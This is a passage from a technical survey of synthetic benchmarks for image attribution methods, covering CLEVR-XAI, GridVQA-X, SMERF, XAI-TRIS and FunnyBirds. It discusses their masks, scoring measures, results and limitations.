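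Integrated Gradients scores 0.71 and 0.53 with the grey baseline, but only 0.27 on both measures with the black baseline that its inventors used. The 0.44 drop in attribution share is larger than the gap between LRP and the plain gradient. With a black baseline, every pixel of the grey floor differs from the baseline and can receive attribution, while a dark object differs from it very little. Photographs have no background colour known to be uninformative, as grey is in CLEVR scenes.

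SmoothGrad did best with 300 noisy copies of the image and a noise level of 0.05. With no more than 100 copies and a noise level of at least 0.10, which is closer to what its inventors recommend, it would have scored at least 0.10 lower in share and 0.08 lower in overlap, hardly better than the plain gradient. Guided Backpropagation has fewer settings, but applying its special rule only in the convolutional layers instead of throughout the network lowered its score by about 0.10.

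LRP's results depend on how the programmer divides the network into layers. The Relation Network contains batch normalisation layers, which after training only rescale and shift their inputs. A programmer can merge each one into a neighbouring layer without changing the network's outputs. Arras and colleagues found that merging didn't improve LRP. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on CLEVR-XAI with much the same version of LRP. Merging left LRP's top-K overlap on simple questions at 0.70 but raised it from 0.54 to 0.63 on complex questions, scored against the Union mask. Excitation Backpropagation's overlap fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61 on simple questions and from 0.66 to 0.62 on complex ones.

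The merged and unmerged networks compute the same function, so they rely on the same pixels, and a method that describes this reliance should give the same map for both. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad do. LRP's lead over the gradient methods on simple questions is too large for the effect of merging to overturn, but small differences between versions of LRP don't mean much.

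Samek helped to invent LRP. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where he works, quotes him as "extremely happy" that it came out among the best methods. BIFOLD's statement is about the journal version, which appeared in May 2022 according to Fraunhofer HHI. The statement describes the same 10,000 images and 140,000 questions. The dataset is public, so anyone can check the ranking.

### Results on complex questions

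For the complex questions, Arras and colleagues again left out wrong answers, along with every question that involves counting and every "is there a ..." question whose correct answer is "no". Each cell below gives attribution share, then top-K overlap.

| Method | Unique | Unique First-non-empty | Union | All Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.82, 0.64 | 0.84, 0.64 | 0.91, 0.70 | 0.96, 0.78 |
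| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.49 | 0.70, 0.51 | 0.87, 0.65 | 0.97, 0.74 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.65, 0.50 | 0.65, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.51 | 0.75, 0.54 |
| Gradient | 0.45, 0.28 | 0.46, 0.29 | 0.56, 0.34 | 0.62, 0.38 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.15, 0.22 | 0.16, 0.23 | 0.27, 0.34 | 0.34, 0.42 |

LRP, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation do nearly as well on the Unique mask as on simple questions, and Guided Backpropagation's share is even higher. But the Unique mask usually covers about two objects, so its chance level is about twice that of Single Object.

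The shares rise from left to right because each mask contains the one before it and so, on any given question, captures at least as much of the attribution. The rise therefore doesn't show that Union describes the network better than Unique does.

A fairer comparison accounts for the size of the additional objects. By a rough calculation from the published averages, LRP gives a pixel on a Unique object about 16 times as much attribution as an even map would. A pixel on the objects that the Union mask adds gets about 1.3 times as much, and a pixel on the remaining objects about 1.2 times. For Integrated Gradients, the three figures are about 13, 2.9 and 2.4. Both methods thus give the program's intermediate objects only slightly more attribution per pixel than irrelevant ones. This may be because the network relies mainly on the Unique objects, but squaring also shrinks faint attribution.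 The figures are approximate because the published mask sizes include questions that Arras and colleagues left out of the scoring.

The exclusions limit what the complex questions can test. The excluded counting questions and comparisons of numbers make up a third of the dataset. Many objects clearly matter at once in these questions, since a network that counts the red things has to detect all of them. The excluded "no" answers raise the same difficulty as classes defined by a missing part, because no object in the scene can serve as the mask. The remaining questions mostly depend on one or two particular objects, with some complicated wording to identify them.

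### Whether the network relies on the target

For simple questions, the network's accuracy is stronger evidence of model reliance than it was in the single-part tests. The attributes are random, so reading the wrong object would give the right answer only half the time for size and material, a third of the time for shape and an eighth of the time for colour. The network got only 1.8% of the simple questions wrong. Even if all these mistakes came from reading the wrong object, spread evenly over the four attributes, the network would have answered only about 1% of the questions correctly by luck.

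This leaves open which part of the target the network uses, and whether it also uses the target's shadow, which the masks exclude. Arras and colleagues scored the methods on colour questions alone, because an object's colour can be seen only on the object itself. LRP's share was 0.87 on these questions, compared with 0.85 on all simple questions. Integrated Gradients scored 0.70 compared with 0.71, and Guided Backpropagation 0.64 compared with 0.58. They conclude that the network focuses on the target whatever the question.

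The check is partly circular, because it uses the maps as evidence about the network that the test relies on to judge them. Still, if the network often relied on shadows to identify shapes and the maps showed this, the share on all questions should be clearly lower than on colour questions. For LRP the difference is only 0.02. A more direct check would be to change the target's colour in the scene description, render the scene again and see whether the answer changes, then do the same with the other objects. The generator makes this easy, but Arras and colleagues deliberately score maps only on unaltered images.

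In one CLEVR-XAI example, the network answered "brown" when asked the colour of a yellow rubber ball. LRP put none of its attribution on the ball and highlighted a small brown cylinder instead. The network had probably used the cylinder, but the mask would give the map a score of zero. In another example, the network called a red ball brown although the maps highlighted the right ball, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the network used the wrong object. Leaving out wrong answers is therefore sensible, but it means the test can't score the cases in which people most want an explanation.

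The accuracy argument is weaker for complex questions. Many have yes-or-no answers, and a network can often answer correctly without carrying out every step of the program. If the question is whether there is a red cube to the left of the sphere, a network that only checks for red cubes will be right whenever there are none, and often when there is one.

### Networks with a known shortcut

Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) criticise CLEVR-XAI in *GridVQA-X* because nobody knows whether its network reasons about positions or takes a shortcut. They trained two networks that differ in this respect and tested whether attribution methods could tell them apart. Their images are grids of flat coloured shapes, with questions such as how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle.

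In one set of images there is always at least one decoy, here a red square that isn't to the left of the circle, so counting all the red squares gives too high a number. The other set has no decoys, so counting all the red squares always works. Belsare and colleagues trained the same transformer, MDETR, on each set. The network trained without decoys was perfect on images without decoys but scored 49% on images with them. It scored only 8% on questions that combine two positions and identify objects by both colour and shape, but still scored 100% on questions that don't mention positions. This is convincing evidence that it had learned the shortcut.

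Belsare and colleagues then tested methods designed for models that combine images and text, using attribution share among other measures. MultiViz had a share of about 0.44 for both networks. MultiSHAP scored 0.62 for the network trained with decoys and 0.69 for the one with the shortcut, so a user who trusted the higher score would have preferred the wrong network. MultiSHAP tended to highlight every object of the right colour and shape, including the decoys. DIME produced maps so diffuse that they overlapped the relevant objects for both networks.

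The strongest part of this evidence is that the maps didn't differ. The scores against the masks are less certain, for the same reason as in CLEVR-XAI's complex questions. Belsare and colleagues count any attribution to decoys as an error because, they say, changing a decoy provably can't affect the answer. That is true of removing a decoy, but moving one to the left of the circle raises the count by one. A network that reasons correctly has to use a decoy's position to exclude it, so a faithful map might well highlight the decoy. The study also didn't test LRP, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, so it doesn't establish that the best methods in CLEVR-XAI would fail to reveal the shortcut.

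### Other architectures and vision-language models

Arras and colleagues' ranking comes from a single, fairly small network, and there is now good reason not to extend it to others. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight backbones, including convolutional networks and several kinds of transformer, and found that rankings from the convolutional networks didn't reliably carry over to the transformers. Grad-CAM's poor result depends even on the details of the Relation Network, since a model that brings in the question earlier would give Grad-CAM grids that vary with the question. Larger models don't solve the problem either, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which used chest X-rays and photographs of pets.

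Researchers have also used questions about images to score attribution maps for large vision-language models, which can answer free-form questions. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong and Jin (2026) used real X-rays on which experts had marked the region relevant to each question. To check whether a model used the marked region, they edited the image there and kept the question only if the edit confirmed that the region was responsible for the model's answer.

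They used the questions that passed the check to test 11 attribution methods on six models, both when the models answered directly and when they reasoned step by step first. The methods often failed to find the evidence that the models had used. The check makes it harder to explain these failures by saying that the model relied on a different region, as one could with CLEVR-XAI's complex questions. However, the test covers only cases in which the model and the experts rely on the same region, so it can't show whether a method would expose a model that relies on the wrong one.

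## Labels set by rules over several objects in SMERF

CLEVR-XAI's complex questions involve several objects, but nobody knows how the network combines them. Kim and colleagues designed SMERF (Simulated ModEl Reasoning Evaluation Framework) so that they could make a network's reasoning more complicated in controlled steps and still know what that reasoning is. They test each network on every possible combination of objects before scoring attribution maps.

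### The images and the rules

The images, called TextBox, are 64 by 64 pixels with a black background. Each contains up to three white objects in random positions: a letter, a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4 pixels. The images are a stylised version of the baseball photograph, with the letter as the bat, the large box as the glove and the small box as the player. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. All images with the same combination form a bucket.

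By analogy with the photograph, Kim and colleagues call the letter the true feature and the boxes spurious features, although in these images a box can determine the label just as properly as a letter. They distinguish three kinds of reliance on the spurious objects:

- no reliance (NR), where the network uses only the letter
- full reliance (FR), where it uses only the boxes
- conditional reliance (CR), where it uses both, and one object determines which other object counts. For example, a network might look for the glove if there is a player and for the bat if there isn't.

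SMERF has seven rules for setting labels. A rule is simple if the label depends on one object and complex if it depends on several. When the label depends on the letter, A means 0 and B means 1.

| Rule | Label | Buckets used |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-FR | 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | 12 |
| Simple-NR | The letter decides | 8 |
| Complex-FR | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 | 12 |
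| Complex-CR1 | With the small box: 1 if the large box is also present, otherwise 0. Without the small box: the letter decides | 10 |
| Complex-CR2 | With the large box: 1 if the small box is also present, otherwise 0. Without the large box: the letter decides | 10 |
| Complex-CR3 | With the small box: the letter decides. Without it: 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | 10 |
| Complex-CR4 | With the large box: the letter decides. Without it: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0 | 10 |

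Some rules use fewer than 12 buckets because they give no label when the letter should decide but is missing.

### One conditional rule in every bucket

Under Complex-CR2, the answer key looks like this.

| Bucket | Objects | Label | Focus on | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Undefined | – | – |
| 2 | A | 0 | Letter | – |
| 3 | B | 1 | Letter | – |
| 4 | Small box | Undefined | – | – |
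| 5 | Small box, A | 0 | Letter | Small box |
| 6 | Small box, B | 1 | Letter | Small box |
| 7 | Large box | 0 | Large box | – |
| 8 | Large box, A | 0 | Large box | Letter |
| 9 | Large box, B | 0 | Large box | Letter |
| 10 | Both boxes | 1 | Both boxes | – |
| 11 | Both boxes, A | 1 | Both boxes | Letter |
| 12 | Both boxes, B | 1 | Both boxes | Letter |

In buckets 7 to 9, the label is 0 because the small box is missing, and adding it would change the label to 1. The key marks only the large box, since a missing object has no pixels to mark. But a network can detect that the small box is missing only by using the rest of the image, so a faithful map might put some attribution on the empty background, which would lower its score.

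The problem is worse for Complex-FR. Kim and colleagues skip the focus score when the relevant object isn't in the image, so the score for this rule comes from only three of the twelve buckets, the ones that contain both boxes.

The key also assumes that the network applies the rule in the order it is written. In bucket 12, the two boxes are enough to determine the label. So are the small box and the letter B, because that pair has label 1 whether the large box is present (bucket 12) or not (bucket 6). A network could use either pair, but the key counts only the boxes as correct and marks the letter as a region the map should avoid. Bucket 8 has a similar problem, since an A without a small box always has label 0. Buckets 9 and 11 don't, because no other combination of their objects determines the label.

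### What accuracy in every bucket verifies

Kim and colleagues tested each network on 400 or 500 new images from every bucket. The networks for the simple rules classified every image correctly. Those for the complex rules were at least 90% accurate in every bucket, and accuracy was lowest for Complex-CR3 on images with both boxes and a B.

High accuracy in every bucket is much stronger evidence than high overall accuracy. If a network ignored one condition of the rule and got every image wrong in one of ten equally large buckets, its overall accuracy could still be 90%, but its accuracy in that bucket would reveal the error. Many buckets also differ by a single object, so the researchers can see whether adding that object changes the prediction exactly when the rule requires it. They conclude that checking all the combinations effectively ensures that the network follows the intended reasoning.

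That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the check shows only which label the network gives for each combination, and several computations can produce the same labels, as in bucket 12. As with the Waldo backgrounds, an irrelevant letter could affect the network's confidence without changing its answer. Researchers could test for this by using the generator to draw the same image with and without the letter and comparing the network's confidence.

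Accuracy also does not show which pixels the network uses. The boxes always contain 100 and 16 white pixels, so the total brightness of an image carries information about which objects are present. A network could use brightness as well as the shapes.

### Results for simple and complex rules

The primary attribution share is the share of attribution on the objects to focus on, and the secondary attribution share is the share on the objects to avoid. Kim and colleagues call a map successful if its primary share is above 0.5, and a failure if its secondary share is larger than its primary share. They tested 15 methods, counting variants separately. Most appeared in the earlier tests, but the new ones include Deep Taylor Decomposition (a relative of LRP) and DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLift scores computed with several reference images.

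On the simple rules, most methods had an average primary share above 0.5. The exceptions were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, which failed in every bucket with both relevant and irrelevant objects. One version of DeepLift was the only method that passed in every such bucket for both simple rules.

The black background probably explains much of this split. As with the grey floor in CLEVR-XAI, Integrated Gradients gives little or no attribution to a background that matches its baseline, which is usually black. Gradient × Input and LRP with its basic rule also give no attribution to black pixels, because they multiply by the pixel's value, which is zero. The four methods that did badly can give black pixels attribution. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with random noise, the scores in the worst buckets fell, even for the simple rules.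 Photographic backgrounds lowered them further.

The primary share fell for every method on the complex rules. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLift barely reached 0.5 on average, and Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP fell further. Only LRP with the epsilon rule, which adds a small constant to keep its divisions stable, succeeded in all buckets of a complex rule, and only on Complex-FR. Every method's average IoU was below 0.5.

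Even an average of 0.5 can reflect poor performance under Complex-CR2, because four of the ten buckets contain no irrelevant objects. A map that highlights every object scores 1 in those four and needs an average primary share of only 0.17 in the other six to reach 0.5 overall. The success rates are more informative because they cover only buckets with both relevant and irrelevant objects. In more than half of the buckets for the complex rules, almost all methods put more attribution on the irrelevant objects than on the relevant ones.

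Even under the simple rules, every method also had a lower primary share when an irrelevant object was present, and the share fell further as the number of objects increased. IoU showed almost none of this trend because it excludes attribution outside the top K pixels.

Under Complex-CR2, most methods succeeded in buckets where the letter was relevant and the small box was not, but all of them failed where the large box was present and the letter was irrelevant. The maps may have given the letter a large share of the attribution regardless of the rule, which would produce this pattern. For 13 of the 15 methods, the worst bucket was the large box with a B, where the key is not ambiguous. The network might use the B as evidence for label 1 and then override it, which would justify some attribution to the letter, but would hardly justify giving it more than the large box.

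Object size doesn't explain all the failures either. Kim and colleagues also compared the average attribution per pixel. Under Simple-FR, the relevant object always had the higher average. Under Simple-NR, the irrelevant objects occasionally had a slightly higher average, and under the complex rules their average was sometimes much higher.

### Different rules, similar maps

Someone who uses an attribution map usually doesn't know the network's rule and hopes to learn it from the map. Kim and colleagues therefore compared Integrated Gradients maps of the same images for networks trained on different rules. The maps highlighted nearly all the objects under every rule. In one image, the large box looked most important even for the network trained on Simple-NR, which should use only the letter. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues showed four networks' maps of one image and asked whether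 any network relied only on the letter. Two did, but the maps gave little help in identifying them.

As in GridVQA-X, the similarity of the maps is stronger evidence than the scores. If two networks rely on different objects but their maps look the same, at least one of the maps is misleading. This evidence consists only of examples, however, and a numerical comparison of maps across rules would strengthen it.

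Kim and colleagues also used a larger network for the complex rules, with an extra convolutional layer and more filters, because smaller networks couldn't learn those rules almost perfectly. The larger network could have contributed to the drop in scores. But they repeated the tests with two standard architectures, AlexNet and VGG16, and again found lower average and worst-case scores for the complex rules. They left DeepLift out of these tests because its software didn't support a layer that both networks use.

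The SMERF experiments also included adversarial training, which trains a network on images slightly altered to fool it. Earlier work had suggested that this makes gradient maps ignore irrelevant objects. It raised the scores of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on the simple rules, but every method still did worse on the complex rules.

### What one score per object leaves out

Even a perfect attribution method can't distinguish some rules if it gives each object only one score. For example, a network might output 1 if both boxes are present (AND), if at least one is (OR), or if exactly one is (exclusive-or, XOR). One principled way to score a box is its Shapley value, which averages the change in output from adding the box over every order in which the objects can be added. With two boxes there are two orders, so each box's score is the average of its effects when added first and when added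 second.

| Rule | Output with no box, one box, both boxes | Score of each box | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | ½ | 1 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1 | ½ | −1 |
| XOR | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | −2 |

AND and OR get identical scores. Under XOR both boxes score 0, although changing either one always changes the output. The interaction in the last column is different for each of the three rules. It is the output with both boxes, minus the outputs with each box alone, plus the output with neither.

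*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) makes the same point about AND and OR for text models that follow a rule about two trigger words. It also tests pairwise interaction scores as a remedy. Computing these scores for the six highest-scoring words takes up to 64 model runs.

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) used sequences of symbols instead of images, with labels set by logical formulas. They worked out every minimal set of inputs that determines the label and checked whether a method's scores matched at least one of these sets. The same check would solve SMERF's problem with bucket 12. They also included inputs that couldn't affect the label, because a score of 0 doesn't always mean "irrelevant". Many methods gave these inputs scores above zero, or scores that varied widely. No method captured all the necessary information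 in every case, so the failures in SMERF can't all be due to its strict answer key.

Even knowing the network exactly doesn't always determine the correct scores. *XAI-Units* includes networks built by hand to compute logical formulas. It gives correct scores for plain AND and OR but lists them as unavailable for formulas in general. It also represents "false" as −1 instead of 0, so methods that multiply by the input can still give a nonzero score to something absent. A separate test covers outputs that depend on an input being exactly 0, where such methods may wrongly give a score of 0. A missing box on SMERF's black background is one such case.

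### Linear and non-linear rules in XAI-TRIS

*XAI-TRIS*, which appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2024, also varies the rule, but it changes how patterns combine with each other and with the background. Its patterns are two tetrominoes (shapes made of four squares), one like a T and one like an L. Each dataset has 40,000 grey images of 64 by 64 pixels. There are four rules:

- In the linear version, a T near the top left means class 0 and an L near the bottom right means class 1.
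- The multiplicative version is the same, except that the shape multiplies the background's values instead of being added to them.
- In the moved version, the T or L can appear anywhere, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- In the XOR version, both shapes are always present, and each is lighter or darker than the background. Class 0 means that both are lighter or both are darker, and class 1 means that they differ.

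The XOR version tests whether a network combines information from more than one shape. Each shape is equally often light or dark in both classes, so a network that used only one shape could do no better than chance.

Unlike SMERF, *XAI-TRIS* can mark where an absent object would have been. In the linear and multiplicative versions, the missing L is as informative as the T that is present, and the L would always be in the same place, so the mask includes both locations. This works only when positions are fixed.

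The backgrounds are random noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes nearby pixels similar, which creates suppressor variables. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example in which one pixel has the value *s* + *d*, where *s* depends on the class and *d* is noise, and a second pixel has the value *d*. The second pixel carries no information about the class by itself, but a model can subtract it from the first to recover *s* exactly.

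*XAI-TRIS* counts attribution to such pixels as an error because it requires important pixels to be associated with the class, either statistically or by construction. But the model uses the second pixel, so a map of what the model relies on should highlight it. The definition is more suitable for a doctor who wants to know which parts of a scan are related to a disease than for someone checking what a network uses.

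The XOR rule is a problem for the definition because no single pixel of either shape is associated with the class. The shapes count as important only because the designers built the label from them.

### Results from XAI-TRIS and how far they agree with SMERF

The researchers tested 16 attribution methods and four baselines that ignore the network: two edge filters, random numbers and the image itself. The three kinds of network were fully connected, convolutional and, for the linear version only, linear. Average accuracy ranged from 86% to 100%, and the researchers scored only images that all the suitable networks had classified correctly.

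They used attribution share, top-K overlap and a measure based on the earth mover's distance. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn the map into the mask, where work is the amount of attribution moved times the distance it moves. They divided it by the largest possible distance between two pixels, about 89, and subtracted the result from 1. Near misses score high on this measure. A map that has the right shape but is nine pixels off scores 0.90, while its attribution share could be zero.

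No method was best in every setting. Scores were mostly lower with smoothed noise than with plain noise, as expected if the networks used the background to remove noise. A simple edge filter beat nearly all the attribution methods on the earth mover's measure in the moved and XOR versions with smoothed noise. But most methods beat the baselines on top-K overlap in most settings, so the main finding depends partly on the measure.

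The visibility of the shapes also matters. *XAI-TRIS* increased the weight of the shapes until the networks could learn the task. On plain noise, the weight was 0.03 in the linear version, 0.1 in the XOR version and 0.575 in the moved version. The moved shapes are therefore very conspicuous, which helps an edge filter, and the paper advises caution about those results.

SMERF and XAI-TRIS both found that methods that do well on a simple rule don't reliably do well on others, and that no method does well on all of them. XAI-TRIS didn't reproduce SMERF's steady decline in performance from simple to complex rules. Maps of the convolutional network scored better than those of the fully connected network on the moved shapes, but worse on the fixed shapes in the multiplicative and XOR versions. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which were designed to deal with suppressors, did best on XOR, where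 both shapes stay in place, but poorly on the moved shapes.

The two tests also penalise different errors. In XAI-TRIS every designed shape is relevant, so a method loses points only for highlighting the background. In SMERF the main difficulty is telling relevant objects from irrelevant ones. An edge filter can do well on the XOR images without any information about the rule, so a high score there is weaker evidence than success in a SMERF bucket with an irrelevant letter.

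### Newer methods on these rules

Gjølbye and colleagues tested a newer method, PatternLocal, on XAI-TRIS. It takes the weights that LIME or a similar method assigns around one image, then measures how strongly each pixel varies with the weighted sum of all the pixels across similar training images. In an XOR example with a suppressor, the plain gradient and LIME give the suppressor a substantial score, while PatternLocal gives it a score close to zero. A score of zero is correct under the XAI-TRIS definition, even though the best classifier in the example needs the suppressor.

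With the fully connected network, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on XOR and on the moved shapes in plain noise. On the moved shapes in smoothed noise, it was no better than the edge filters, and sometimes worse. As in CLEVR-XAI, the researchers used the correct masks to tune the methods, though on separate images. This favoured PatternLocal, which had more settings to tune than any other method. Several of the others, including the plain gradient and DeepLift, had none.

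On brain scans with artificial lesions, PatternLocal put 3% of its attribution on the lesions, compared with 11% for Integrated Gradients and 5% for the better edge filter. It did best on the earth mover's distance only when the researchers kept just the regions with scores above 0.9.

Another approach changes the images instead of the attribution method. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) used an 8 by 8 pixel version of XAI-TRIS with smoothed noise. They applied five transformations meant to reduce correlations between pixels, trained new networks on the transformed images, and tested 16 methods. Three transformations brought average scores almost back to the level for plain noise, although the gains varied a lot between methods and networks.

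The networks were also new, so the maps may have improved because the networks relied less on the background. If so, some of the attribution that XAI-TRIS had counted as false accurately described the original networks. The theory behind the approach is also unsettled. In a two-variable example, partial regression was the only one of the five transformations that removed the suppressor from the best possible classifier, but it was among the least effective on the images.

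*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) tests FLUENT, which explains each prediction by selecting a logical rule instead of producing a map. The paper's synthetic images contain patterns from a set of 16, at random positions and sizes. Each class has two possible rules, each mentioning eight patterns, and four patterns are irrelevant to every rule. The test can therefore check both whether FLUENT recognises the patterns and whether it selects the right rule. A rule can include the absence of a pattern, and FLUENT retrieves example images to show what is missing, which highlighting a region of the original image could not do.

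## Removing parts of rendered birds in FunnyBirds

In the tests described so far, researchers mostly inferred what a network uses from the images it classifies correctly. In FunnyBirds, Hesse and colleagues also measure what it uses by rendering each bird again without one of its parts and recording how the network's output changes. They then compare these changes with the attribution map. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on a method that links attribution maps to named features such as a yellow beak.

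### Fifty species built from 26 parts

The birds are cartoon-like 3D models. They all have the same neutral body, with a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings attached. Hesse and colleagues designed 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, which differ in shape, colour or both. The parts can be combined in 4 × 3 × 4 × 9 × 6 = 2,592 ways, from which Hesse and colleagues drew 50 at random to be the species.

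In FunnyBirds, a part must have an ordinary one-word name and must attach directly to the body, so that removing one part never leaves another floating. Within those limits, the parts should be as fine-grained as possible.

FunnyBirds has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds. When Hesse and colleagues removed all five parts, classification was no better than guessing, so neither the body nor the background indicates the species.

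The camera angle sometimes hides a part. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, calculated that the visible parts of a complete bird match only one species in 91% to 94% of images. They counted a part as visible if it covered at least 15 pixels.

### Why rendering differs from masking

Researchers usually remove a beak from a photograph by painting over its pixels, for example in grey. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024), which adapts the single-removal test to photographs, describes two problems with this. The network was probably never trained on birds with grey patches, so its output may change because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the beak is gone. The patch can also add evidence, as the spider-shaped mask did, because a patch cut to the beak's outline still shows the beak's shape.

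Rendering the scene without the beak leaves no outline of it, but if a network were trained only on complete birds, a bird without a beak would still be unlike its training images. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed between zero and five randomly chosen parts from each bird in half of the training images. Ngo and colleagues found that 41.3% of the training images lack at least one part, which is close to the 41.7% expected if each number of removed parts from zero to five were equally likely.

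An incomplete bird can belong to several species. Species 10 and 24, for instance, differ only in their wings, so without wings they look the same. Hesse and colleagues accept every species that has all the remaining parts as a valid answer. If *k* species are valid, the network's loss on the image is

−(1/*k*) Σ log *p*(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the probability the network gives to species *c*, and the sum runs over the valid species. The loss is smallest when each valid species gets a probability of 1/*k*. For a wingless bird of species 24, that means 50% for species 10 and 50% for species 24. For a bird with no parts at all, it means 2% for each of the 50 species.

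This training keeps incomplete birds in-distribution, although some kinds are rare. If all numbers of removed parts are equally likely, about one training image in 60 lacks only the beak, which is about 17 images per species. Complete birds are 35 times as common.

The training probably also changes what the network relies on. A network might classify complete birds well without using the eyes. But some training images show a bird with only eyes and feet, and the network can give the right probabilities for those only if it uses both. The results therefore describe networks whose training favors using every part, unlike that of most image classifiers.

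### How many parts a network can ignore

Only 50 of the 2,592 possible part combinations are used as species, so a complete bird usually shows more parts than a network needs to identify it. On average, about 0.9 of the 49 other species share a given bird's tail and wings (49/54), and about 0.2 also share its feet (49/216). For a species drawn at random, the tail and wings are enough to identify it about 41% of the time, and the tail, wings and feet about 81% of the time. In those cases, a network can classify a complete bird correctly without using its beak or eyes.

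A sufficient part set is a group of a bird's parts that no other species has in full. The useful sets are minimal, meaning that removing any part would leave a group that another species also has. A bird can have several minimal sets, and they can overlap.

The redundancy also means that each part carries information about the others. A FunnyBird's wings and beak narrow down which tail it can have, whereas CLEVR's generator picks every object's attributes independently. Ngo and colleagues found that networks use these correlations between parts. They trained a network on 40 species to name each of the five parts from the whole image, then tested it on the other ten species, which combine the same parts in new ways.

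On species from the training set, the network named each part correctly 94% to 99% of the time. On the new species, it named the tail correctly only 26% of the time. In 75% of its errors, it named the variant that most often accompanies one of the bird's other parts, compared with about 60% expected by chance. Ngo and colleagues had trained this network to name parts even when the image didn't show them. Training it only on visible parts raised its accuracy on visible tails to just 42%. Their networks were smaller than those of Hesse and colleagues and were trained on fewer images, but the result shows that removing a part's pixels doesn't necessarily remove the information a network has about that part.

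This invented example applies the FunnyBirds measures to one bird. Three other species, X, Y and Z, share some of its parts, as shown below. Any combination of its parts found in another species is also found in at least one of X, Y and Z. The network's output for the bird's own species starts at 10.

| Part | Same in X | Same in Y | Same in Z | Fall in output without it | Share of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
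| Beak | Yes | Yes | No | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Eyes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Feet | Yes | No | Yes | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Tail | No | Yes | Yes | 4.0 | 0.35 |
| Wings | Yes | No | No | 2.0 | 0.09 |

Only the tail rules out X. (Species 3 and 22 in the real dataset also differ only in their tails.) Either the feet or the wings rule out Y, and either the beak or the wings rule out Z. The minimal sufficient part sets are therefore {tail, wings} and {tail, beak, feet}.

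### Turning explanations into part scores

FunnyBirds covers several kinds of explanation, so Hesse and colleagues convert each one into a common form. They compute a number for each part, called its part importance, and a set *P* of the parts that the explanation marks as important.

For an attribution map, FunnyBirds computes a part's importance by summing the scores on the part's pixels. It first widens each part's mask with a 5 by 5 pixel square to include the edges. This matters most for small parts. An eye of 6 by 6 pixels grows to 10 by 10, nearly three times the area. A part belongs to *P* if its importance is more than *t*% of the total attribution. The same method applies to attention maps, which show how a transformer combines information from different patches.

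When scores are summed within each part, a map with the same score everywhere ranks the parts by size, so it can look informative if the large parts also matter most to the network. Summing also lets positive and negative scores cancel, so a beak with 50 points of positive attribution and 50 of negative attribution gets an importance of 0.

Hesse and colleagues treat LIME's output as a binary mask, in which each pixel is either important or not. A part belongs to *P* if *t*% of its pixels are important. They define no part importance for binary masks, so their results table shows 0 for the measures that need it. These zeros don't mean that LIME failed a test. LIME computes a coefficient for each superpixel, which other researchers could have used to rank the parts.

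ProtoPNet, a network designed to be easier to interpret, compares patches of the image with prototypes, which are patches of training images. Each prototype has a box in the test image, whose score is its similarity to the prototype times the prototype's weight for the species. Hesse and colleagues sum these scores over all the species' prototypes to get a part's importance, and a part belongs to *P* if the boxes cover *t*% of it. A large box over the beak and eyes therefore adds its score to both parts, even if only the beak resembled the prototype.

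They say there may be no single correct way to make these conversions, and they advise caution when comparing different kinds of explanation. They can set *t* automatically, at the value that best balances the measures that use *P*. If *t* is 10 for the example bird, *P* = {beak, tail}.

### Checking the set of important parts

Four measures use *P*. Each formula below gives the score for a single image. The reported score is the average over the test set, and higher is better.

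The controlled synthetic data check (CSDC) compares *P* with the sufficient part sets *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on, and keeps the best match:

CSDC = maxᵢ |*P* ∩ *S*ᵢ| / |*S*ᵢ|.

The example explanation includes one of the two parts in {tail, wings} and two of the three in {tail, beak, feet}, so it scores 2/3. Hesse and colleagues leave out misclassified images. They argue that a network with almost perfect accuracy must use at least one of the sufficient sets.

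Accepting any sufficient set avoids the problem with SMERF's bucket 12, where two pairs of objects each determined the label but the answer key allowed only one. But an explanation can get full marks for naming {tail, beak, feet} when the network uses {tail, wings}. Guessing also scores fairly well, with an average of 0.57 for picking two of the example bird's five parts at random. The sets depend on the species and not on the view, so they can include a part that the camera angle hides.

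The preservation check (PC) and deletion check (DC) test the explanation on the network itself. The software renders the bird with only the parts in *P*, giving image *x*′, and with every part except those in *P*, giving *x*″. If *f* is the species the network predicts, then

PC = [*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*)] and DC = [*f*(*x*″) ≠ *f*(*x*)],

where the brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. If the important parts are enough for the network, the prediction should survive when only they remain. If the network needs them, the prediction should change when they are gone.

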